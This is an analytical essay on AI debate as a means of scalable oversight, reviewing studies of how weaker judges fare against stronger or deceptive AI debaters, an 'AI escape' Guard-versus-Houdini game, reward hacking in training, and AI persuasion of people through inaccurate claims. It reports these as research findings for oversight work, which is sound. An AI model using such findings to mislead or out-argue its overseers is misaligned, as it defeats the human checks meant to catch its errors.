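Between the 15 minutes of preparation and the first speech, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. The debaters also estimated how likely the supporting side was to win at least half of the *other* debates on the same motion, whose outcomes did not depend on their own ability. Accurate estimates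 improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

Debaters assigned to support the motion rated the facts that helped it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident in the supporting side's chances in other debates. Sides were assigned at random, so Schwardmann and colleagues can attribute both gaps to the assignment. After an hour of debate the gaps were about 5 and 8 points, so hearing the other side hadn't clearly reduced them. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. Among more experienced debaters, the gap on facts was about half the usual size, but the gap in confidence was no smaller.

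These changes are too modest to count as conversion. When the debaters divided money between charities before the debate, their assigned side did not significantly affect their choices. But they had spent only 15 minutes with their side, while a lawyer may spend a year on a client's case.

Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that an advocate is right. When both advocates come to believe more in their own side, both can sound sincere, and a judge who watches for signs of lying may find none. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their side received higher marks. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that believing a case makes a debater more persuasive, although a side with better arguments might be easier to believe and to argue. If belief does help, judges will sometimes reward advocates for sincerely believing something false.

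Self-persuasion could also affect which legal disputes reach trial. In the earlier example of a $100,000 dispute, the parties went to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differed by more than 20 percentage points. If lawyers react as these debaters did, being on opposite sides would create a gap of about 6 points even if both had the same information.

### Debate champions against AI

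Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions.

Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's ratings on a 100-point scale, relative to the control group.

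| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the change could be due to chance, and the AI was still ahead by about 4 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, the average donation was about 21 pence higher after talking to AI and about 7 pence higher after talking to a professional canvasser.

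These effects are changes in opinion, so they don't convert directly to Elo points. But among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the human group. If each switch from opposing to supporting counts as a win, AI was roughly 100 to 190 Elo points ahead.

Most of this lead seems to come from speed and length. The AI models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A formal debate gives both sides the same speaking time or word limit, which would remove much of this advantage. The result is weak evidence that AI would beat champions under tournament rules,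 though it shows that AI can at least match them in short written exchanges.

The experiments also had no opposing advocate. Each persuader talked to one person, who could object but hadn't prepared a case and had no reason to look for mistakes. The persuaders all argued for the same position on each issue, so the results don't show whether the other side would have been easier or harder to argue.

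The lack of an opponent matters because participants were poor at spotting false claims, some of which a well-informed opponent might have exposed. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

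## Measuring the advantage of the true side in AI debate

Unlike courts, AI researchers can directly measure how much it helps to argue the true side, because they know the correct answers and can have the same debaters argue both sides.

### Two ratings for each debater

Khan and colleagues rated 20 AI debaters, built from four language models that used various methods to improve their arguments. Each debater got one Elo rating for debates in which it argued for the correct answer and another for debates in which it argued for the incorrect one. The researchers looked for the ratings that best reproduced the actual win rates under the Elo formula, with C − I as the true side's lead. C is the correct-answer rating of the debater on the true side, and I is the incorrect-answer rating of its opponent. Suppose a debater's two ratings are 150 and −50. If it debates a copy of itself, C − I is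 200 whichever copy gets the correct answer. The copies' skill cancels out, so the 200 points are the true-side advantage. (In the earlier example of two advocates who swapped sides, the advantage was only half the distance between A's two results. A's opponent changed sides too, so the distance counted the advantage twice.)

Between equal debaters, then, judge accuracy and the true-side advantage are the same measurement in different units:

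advantage = 400 × log10(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A judge who picks the correct answer 76 percent of the time makes about 3.17 correct choices for every mistake. The base-10 logarithm of 3.17 is about 0.5, and multiplying it by 400 gives an advantage of about 200 points. At 88 percent accuracy, the advantage is about 346 points.

The measurement is fair only if the correct side has no other advantage. AI judges tend to prefer longer arguments and answers in certain positions, so Khan and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words, had both debaters write at the same time, and showed the AI judge each debate twice, with the order reversed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, also tested debates in which the models took turns, and in five of six pairings the judge clearly favored the model that spoke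 second. If the correct side had always spoken second, the advantage of speaking last would have looked like an advantage of being correct.

### Stories the judge can't read

The first experiments used human debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that one-turn and two-turn debates about short stories did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate worked better than consultancy. But when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate no longer helped.

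Khan and colleagues got the same design to work with AI debaters. They chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that most readers with only 45 seconds for the story had got wrong. In each three-round debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could quote the story, and software marked quotations as verified if the words appeared there.

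The AI judge in the table is GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The human judges were 21 paid workers. The researchers chose them from a group of 30 because they agreed with each other and explained their decisions well.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a consultant | With a debate | True-side advantage in debate (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 200 |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 346 |

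The debates account for only part of the 346-point advantage. People who saw only the question and the two answers chose correctly 60 percent of the time, which is equivalent to a 70-point advantage. If the two effects add up, the debates contributed about 276 points, though this figure is rough because the unaided judges answered a different set of questions. The AI judge performed at chance without help, so nearly all of its 200 points came from the debates.

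The most common reason human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate was that the debater with the correct answer had quoted the wrong passages, which happened in two-thirds of the misjudged debates. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater never used it. In about three-quarters of the misjudged consultancies, the problem was instead that the judge couldn't get a consultant with the wrong answer to reveal the evidence against it.

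### More persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly by having a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model pick the most convincing one. Like the judge, the second model hadn't read the story, and neither model was told which answer was correct. This selection helped debaters more when they argued for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so the true-side advantage grew with a debater's overall rating. On new questions, judges were also more accurate when copies of a higher-rated debater argued against each other.

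In consultancy, by contrast, the same kind of selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones, which left the misleading consultants more room to improve. But the debaters came from similar models with similar training, so the presence of an opponent probably explains why debate and consultancy differed. A better debater on the true side can use the story to expose its opponent's false claims, while a consultant never faces a reply. The better debaters also used more verified quotes and fewer invented ones, and accurate quotes should help the side that the story supports.

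The additive model assumed that the true side is worth the same number of points to every debater. In these debates it was worth more to better debaters, so the 200 points apply to one strong debater from 2023, one judge and one kind of question.

Later evidence mostly supports the finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, but it is weaker. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks, with smaller improvements. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 sets of debating instructions, then repeatedly kept the most persuasive half and had a model write variations on them. Instructions with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate judgments, with a correlation of 0.89. But that figure comes from one small model and ten questions, and the researchers deliberately kept some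 very poor instructions in the pool, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In one run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two rounds of selection, so judges' accuracy may not keep rising with persuasiveness.

Human judges were also less accurate with lower-rated debaters in Khan and colleagues' tests. But they were almost equally accurate with two of those debaters whom AI judges had rated 139 points apart, so ratings from AI judges are an imperfect guide to what persuades people.

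### When the judge already knows the answer

The true side can have a large advantage even when debate doesn't help the judge. A judge who would get 80 percent of the questions right unaided favors the true side by about 240 rating points before the debate starts. If she still gets 80 percent right afterward, the debaters' ratings will show that advantage even though the debate didn't improve her accuracy.

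This distinction explains much of what Kenton and colleagues found. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debate nine sets of questions before judges that were weaker or equally strong. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but it didn't beat letting the judge read the article. On questions about mathematics, logic, science and similar subjects, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped a little or not at all. Khan and colleagues had tried a similar setup with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On nine of ten standard tests, the model did better by answering directly.

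Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly to blame. Developers train and test models mainly on direct questions, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. The researchers suggest training models specifically as judges, which might produce better results from the same debates.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues measured what judges believed before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments with people included 507 participants, but the main comparison uses 92 who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again.

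| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | True-side advantage after (Elo points) | Change (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 53 | +114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 390 | +90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 230 | −75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −17 | −184 |

Final accuracy alone overstates how much the debates helped GPT-5.2 as a judge compared with people. GPT-5.2 finished with much higher accuracy, but it already had most of the answers right before the debates, and the debates moved people slightly further toward the truth. Claude Sonnet 4 also finished well ahead of the human judges, even though the debates seem to have made it less accurate, a decline that could be due to chance. Three other commercial models hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, started out fairly accurate and ended up doing no better than guessing.

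The human improvement is real but probably smaller than 114 points. The 92 people started unusually low, and a group that starts low by bad luck tends to improve whatever it reads. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent, a change of about 70 points. Fifty-eight people switched to the correct answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

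The accuracy of people who questioned a single consultant went from 51 to 49 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. That is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on a single AI adviser. But only 80 people questioned a consultant and 92 read a debate, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate, then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58 percent of the time, which, with so few people, isn't clearly different from the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers take the result as a sign that the benefit transfers, but it is also consistent with no benefit.

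### Why the advantage varies

Khan and colleagues' human judges gave the true side an advantage of about 346 points, while Carro and colleagues' three groups gave it around 60. The most obvious explanation is that Khan's judges could rely on verified quotations, which made their task close to Milgrom and Roberts' model, where parties can mislead only by omission. The people in Carro's experiment had no text to check claims against and were told not to look anything up. If one copy of Claude wrote that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976 and the other denied that a market for supersonic passenger flights existed, the reader had to decide which sounded right.

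Khan and colleagues found that the AI judge became less accurate when debaters could write arguments but not use verified quotations, and more accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side on balance, presumably because explaining away an awkward passage is easier than finding one that supports a false answer.

Marking quotations as verified also isn't enough. With its early instructions, the AI judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. It began to discount the unverified ones only after the researchers rewrote the instructions.

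Quotations can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments, though. Khan's judges had a week of training, earned $35 an hour and judged dozens of debates and consultancies, while Carro's participants each read one. Carro and colleagues also wrote their own statements and didn't have experts check them, and any mistakes in the supposedly correct answers would lower the measured accuracy.

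The judge's ability matters too. In Khan's experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than two weaker AI judges at every level of debater strength, and it separated good debaters from bad ones more clearly. This fits Katz's point that an erratic judge shrinks every difference in points. Combining several judges should have the opposite effect, and accuracy did rise from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent when the researchers pooled up to six human judgments of the same question and gave confident judges more weight. The pooled accuracy is equivalent to an advantage of more than 500 points for the true side. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so pooling also evened out the debaters' mistakes.

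A more capable judge doesn't always benefit more from debate. Following Kenton's results, Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, and Gemma-3-4B may be too weak to follow the argument. The human results don't fit this idea well, because the researchers assume the gap is largest for human judges, yet these judges benefited. The judges also differed in how much they already knew, which could explain the pattern without any ideal gap.

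A judge's prior beliefs can outweigh the debate. Carro and colleagues first asked each participant about the general topic, such as whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist. Among the 92 participants, accuracy on the specific question rose from 62 to 70 percent for those with the correct general belief and from 20 to 44 percent for those with the wrong one. The debate narrowed the gap between the two groups from about 325 Elo points to 190, but those with the wrong general belief still sided with the false statement more often than not.

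The researchers also gave AI judges right or wrong beliefs through their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13 to 8 percent correct when it had the wrong belief, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. The results may mostly reflect which instruction each model prioritized.

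### Debaters that argue badly for falsehoods

Developers train their models to be honest, which makes some of them poor liars. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when prompted not to. If the debater on the false side conceded every time, judge accuracy would be 100 percent and the formula would give truth an infinite advantage. But that accuracy would not show how well the judge would cope with a model that was willing to lie.

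The researchers tried giving the debater with the wrong answer separate advice on how to deceive. Judge accuracy rose, usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. They therefore gave both sides the same instructions and adjusted those instructions to raise the debaters' Elo ratings rather than the judge's accuracy. They also chose wrong answers that were fairly plausible given the story. These steps reduced the problem on the stories, but rewording the instructions didn't solve it on general-knowledge and mathematics questions.

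Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates have a related problem. The debater assigned the false statement also had to defend a broader falsehood, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers added this rule to stop honest models from drifting toward the same position in different words. Without the rule, a dishonest debater would probably concede that Concorde existed and dispute only the ban. Both sets of experiments may therefore overstate the advantage of the true side against a model that is willing to lie and good at it.

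Carro and colleagues (2025) studied belief separately from truth. They asked four models moral and other subjective questions, and treated an answer as the model's belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. The models then debated both sides of 145 questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers calculated separate ratings for each model when it argued for its belief and when it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs. In Schwardmann's study, human debaters also got higher marks when their beliefs matched their assigned side.

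Carro and colleagues read this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own opinions are at least as good an explanation. One question asked whether a judge in court should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Most AI models, including the judge, presumably think not, so the debater arguing against the bribe is defending both its own view and the judge's. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. That is roughly equivalent to a 295-point advantage for the favored side, while about 200 points separated the best and worst debaters.

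The quality of the arguments also suggests that the judge explains why the models lost when arguing against their beliefs. The researchers had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments by the same debater without telling it which ones matched the debater's beliefs. It rated the arguments against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the models had lost because they argued insincere positions badly, we would expect those arguments to be rated worse.

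If belief makes a debater more persuasive, it helps the true side only when the belief is true. Two copies of one model normally share their mistakes. On a question the model gets wrong, the copy arguing for the false answer would be sincere, and the copy arguing for the correct answer would have to defend something it "believes" is false. The true side's average advantage could still be large, because a capable model is usually right, but it would be smallest on the questions where a developer most needs the judge to correct the model.

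Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer that the same model would give if asked directly, and its opponent argues for the other answer. In open consultancy, a single model chooses which answer to argue for and has no opponent. Judges of open consultancy were as easily convinced when the model chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. With an opponent, judges accepted correct choices slightly less often but were much better at rejecting the model's mistakes.

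## Testing AI debates between unequal debaters

Most measurements of the true-side advantage come from debates in which a model argued against a copy of itself. They show how much arguing the true side helps when the debaters are equally skilled, but not how often the true side wins against a more skilled opponent.

### The skill gap and the gap to the judge

An AI debate involves two differences in ability, which papers often treat as one. The skill gap is between the two debaters. The other gap is between both debaters and the judge, and it is the reason for holding a debate, since a judge who knew as much as the debaters wouldn't need them.

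The gap between the two debaters can be large when there is no gap between the debaters and the judge, and vice versa. If two copies of a leading model argue about chemistry in front of a teenager, the debaters are equal but both are far ahead of the judge. A debating champion is much more skilled than a beginner, but if they argue in front of a professor, neither may have an edge over the judge.

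Most experiments vary only the gap between the debaters and the judge. Khan and colleagues created this gap by hiding the story from the judge. In the main tests of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters and varied the judge, from a small open model up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Carro and colleagues likewise kept Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and changed only the judge. When such papers report that judges do well with stronger debaters, both debaters have improved together, so the skill gap between them is still zero even if each has gained 300 Elo points.

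A developer can't always use equally skilled debaters. One that distrusts its newest model might want an older, better-understood model to argue against it, and the older model would probably be the weaker debater.

### What Khan's tournament implies

Some of Khan's debaters did face much stronger opponents in the tournament that produced their ratings. It ran for four rounds and mostly paired debaters with similar records. Each of the 40 matches covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers in between. The paper reports one win rate per match, averaged over both assignments, without separate rates for correct and wrong answers.

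The most lopsided match was between Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model. Claude 2.1 also revised its draft arguments using the most helpful of another model's critiques, while GPT-3.5-Turbo submitted its first attempt. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 won 86.5 percent of the debates.

Claude 2.1's overall win rate of 86.5 percent implies that it usually won even when it was wrong. It had the correct answer in exactly half the debates, so the overall rate is the average of its win rates when right and when wrong. The first can't exceed 100 percent, so the second must be at least 2 × 86.5 − 100, or 73 percent.

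Two weaker judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, later read the same transcripts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published win rates, and Khan and colleagues do not report them.

| Judge | Stronger debater's overall win rate | Its lowest possible win rate when wrong | Highest possible judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 73% | 63.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.7% | 57% | 71% |
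| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70.5% | 41% | 79.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in this match was at most 63.5 percent, compared with 76 percent when one of the best debaters argued against a copy of itself. With about 580 debates, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points on the overall win rate and 6 points on the bound. Even if accuracy were 67 percent, the stronger debater would have won about two-thirds of the debates in which it argued for the wrong answer.

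These bounds assume that the stronger debater won every time it was right, which is unlikely, especially before an erratic judge. The additive model gives a more realistic estimate. If Claude 2.1 was 400 points more skilled and arguing the true side was worth 200 points, as it was in the debates between copies, then Claude 2.1 was 600 points ahead when right and 200 ahead when wrong. It would win 97 percent of debates when right and 76 percent when wrong, an average of 86.5 percent.

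The match is good evidence that a large skill gap can outweigh the advantage of arguing the true side, but it can't establish those two numbers. A lead of about 345 points and a true-side advantage of 100 would fit the result equally well, and Claude 2.1 would then win 80 percent of the time when arguing the false side. The smaller advantage may be more accurate, because Khan and colleagues found that arguing the true side helped weaker debaters less. Based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, this version of Claude 2.1 ranked twelfth out of 20 and its opponent ranked last.

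The weaker judges' results fit Katz's point that a more erratic judge shrinks every difference. If using GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge cut both quantities by 60 percent, to 160 and 80 points, the stronger debater would win about 71 percent of debates overall and 61 percent when wrong. A weaker debater arguing for the right answer would then win 39 percent of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the worst of the three judges, and only 24 percent with the best. That doesn't justify choosing a bad judge, because with equal debaters GPT-3.5-Turbo would be right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best judge.

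A debater must win more than 75 percent of its debates overall for the calculation to prove that it won most of those in which it argued for the wrong answer. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, a debater did so in four of the 40 matches. In two of those four, versions of GPT-4-Turbo beat versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo 83 and 82 percent of the time, so they won at least 66 and 64 percent of the debates in which they argued for the wrong answer.

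The fourth match had GPT-3.5-Turbo on both sides. One debater submitted its first attempt at each argument, while the other wrote 16 and submitted the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The debater with 16 attempts won 77 percent of the debates, and so at least 55 percent of those in which it argued for the wrong answer. In court, this would count as a difference in effort rather than skill, like a well-paid lawyer's extra hours. The result shows that using the same model on both sides doesn't make the debaters equal if one gets more computing power.

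Part of that lead came from tailoring the arguments to the judge, because GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments and judged the debates. The same arguments won 73 percent of the time when Claude 2.1 was the judge and 64 percent when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. At those rates, the calculation no longer proves that the better-resourced version usually won when it argued for the wrong answer.

All these models are now about three years old, and the results may be weak evidence about debates between two capable models. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo lost each of the four matches, and it may have been bad at finding the right passage in a long story. A debater that never quotes the decisive sentence is like a tenant who doesn't bring her receipts. Two current models would probably both find the sentence, and the gap between them might then be much smaller, as it is between two qualified lawyers.

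Kenton and colleagues also ran debates between different models in 2024. They sampled 512 pairings among five debaters, which made only opening arguments, and gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. All five did better with the correct answer. Ratings differed less between debaters when the judge could see everything they saw than when the judge relied on them for passages from a hidden article. The rating gap between two models may therefore depend on the kind of question.

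They also noticed that the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability suggested, and suspected that the judges preferred arguments from their own model family. A measured skill gap between models from different companies may therefore partly reflect such a bias. Like Khan and colleagues, they don't report how often the weaker debater won when it argued for the correct answer.

### What a 51.7 percent success rate means

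Engels and colleagues tried to predict how well oversight would work as the gap in ability between the overseen system and its weaker overseer grew. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted their three-piece function, in which skill at a task is flat up to a lower threshold of general ability, rises in a straight line to an upper threshold, and is flat again above it. Between the thresholds, skill rises by α points for each point of general ability. If α is 0.5, a model with a general ability rating 400 points higher is 200 points better at the task.

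The researchers applied this to four games: the party game Mafia, debate, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and wins by picking the correct answer. Both debaters are Houdinis, even though one of them argues for the truth. The ratings therefore compare judges with debaters, so they can't show what happens when one debater is better than the other.

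On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues call this promising for oversight, since a specialized judge might stay effective against extremely persuasive debaters. They also note that the debaters' lack of improvement is to be expected in an adversarial game. When both sides improve together, each has better arguments to answer, so the gains can cancel out. This would not happen if the liar improved and the opponent stayed the same. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, even the judges hardly improved with general ability.

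The best-known number in the paper is a 51.7 percent success rate for debate when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability. This is the rate for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. The oversight succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so the researchers multiply the chances of success at each step and choose the number of steps that gives the highest product. For example, two steps that each succeed 72 percent of the time succeed together about 52 percent of the time.

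A judge who flips a coin is right in half of all debates, so debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is only about 12 Elo points better than chance. The other three games had success rates between 9 and 14 percent, but random play almost never wins them, so their rates can't be compared directly with debate's. For stronger target systems, debate's success rate falls toward 50 percent, which means the judge learns practically nothing from the debate.

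The estimate is also an extrapolation, because no two of the tested models were 400 points apart. They spanned 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from a small Llama model to the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. The debates used 20 questions from each data set. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and say that the important next step is to try more realistic games.

Their three-piece function would still be useful for studying unequal debaters if researchers measured its slope in the right contest. Suppose arguing the true side adds 200 points and the liar is 400 points ahead in general ability. If half of that lead carries over into debating skill, the true side wins 50 percent of the time. If all of it does, the true side wins 24 percent of the time, and if both debaters are above the upper threshold, it wins 76 percent. Nobody seems to have estimated which of these cases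 best describes current models.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, using much newer models. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an assigned answer, and the judge can see the whole problem.

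In the baseline, a proposer argued for its solution with no critic. The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test that requires the solver to infer a rule from a few colored grids. They scored judges on recognizing both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepted everything would do badly.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Critic's effect on judge's score (points) |
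|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

The critic improved the judge's score in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The gap in ability between critic and judge doesn't explain which pairings improved. Among the three pairings that worked on programming problems, only the one with the smallest gap in problem-solving ability benefited.

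Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions better explained when a critic helped. First, the critic had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the problem and solution alone. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims. A review of the transcripts found that the judges that benefited usually worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the disagreement instead of testing who was right.

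Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable overall. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test both conditions before relying on a critic, which seems sensible even if five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer incorrect solutions than without a critic, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Rejecting more wrong solutions is more useful for training than accepting more correct ones, because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

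Further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. Judges who read only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time as judges who also read the rebuttals. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. had also found that extra rounds didn't help.

Rebuttals may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a deliberately weakened judge. Accuracy was lowest when the judge heard only the proposer, higher when it also heard a critic, and highest when the proposer could reply to the critic. Results for the weakened judge with the reply nearly matched those for the standard judge without the reply. A model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so a reply that changes few verdicts at first may become useful later.

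Elasky's first condition implies that a weaker critic can help only while it is still better than the judge at spotting errors, however far it is behind the proposer. But these critics were free to agree, and nobody asked them to mislead the judge. In the successful pairings, the judges' accuracy ended up within 3 points of their critics'. If a judge's accuracy follows a good critic's so closely, it matters how the same judge would respond to an equally capable critic that was lying.

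### Stronger and weaker models in the same discussion

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) did vary the gap between the participants, though in a discussion without a judge. Two copies of one model and a third, different model answered mathematics problems separately, read each other's answers and then revised their own over four rounds. The third model either gave its honest answer or was given a plausible wrong one and told to defend it.

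In one set of trials, two copies of Qwen-7B, a small open model, exchanged answers once with a third model. When the third model was Gemma-3-12B, which was 9 percentage points more accurate than Qwen-7B, the exchange made the Qwen copies 8 points more accurate than they would have been in a group of three Qwens. When the third model was GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points more accurate, they gained 17 points.

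The stronger model was also more harmful when it argued for a wrong answer. After one exchange, Qwen copies that had started with the right answer gave it up 6.0 percent of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and 2.6 percent against Gemma-3-12B. By the fourth round, changing GPT-OSS-120B from honest to adversarial lowered the Qwen copies' accuracy by 27.6 points, more than the 21 points they had gained from its honest help.

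Correct answers still had a considerable advantage. Qwen copies that were wrong adopted an honest partner's right answer about 60 percent of the time, ten times the rate at which copies that were right gave in to the stronger liar. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because a copy with the right answer often had another copy agreeing with it. Mathematics also favors the honest side, since even a small model can check some of the steps. Nilayam and colleagues measured how far models trust a stronger model, which is related to debate, but their test had no opponent to expose the lie.

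In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had better and worse AI advocates argue opposite sides of 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland before a range of AI judges. They chose appeals on which the original judges had disagreed. This design can show how much a verdict depends on who wrote the arguments, which is a good test of a legal assistant. It can't show whether the better advocate misled the judge, because these cases have no agreed right answer. The debates on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* have the same limitation.

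No experiment from 2026 seems to have matched a stronger debater against a weaker one on questions with known answers and reported how often each won when arguing for the wrong answer.

### The experiment that is missing

The necessary experiment would be fairly simple. Five models that differ widely in debating skill would be paired in every combination, and each pair would debate 400 questions twice, switching sides so that each model defends both the correct and the wrong answer. That makes 8,000 debates, plus 2,000 between copies of the same model to measure the advantage of defending the correct answer. Each win rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With three rounds per debate and a judge that reads each transcript in both orders, the experiment would take around 80,000 model calls, compared with about 5 million in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study.

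The main result would be the true side's win rate at each skill gap when the weaker debater defends the truth. If the true-side advantage is the same at every skill level, that rate should fall as the additive model predicts. If the win rate instead levels off at, say, 40 percent however skilled the liar becomes, the truth gives an honest debater some protection that the opponent's skill can't remove, as in Osório and Luppi's model. If truth helps weak debaters less, as Khan and colleagues found, a weak honest debater will start losing most of its debates at a gap well below 200 points.

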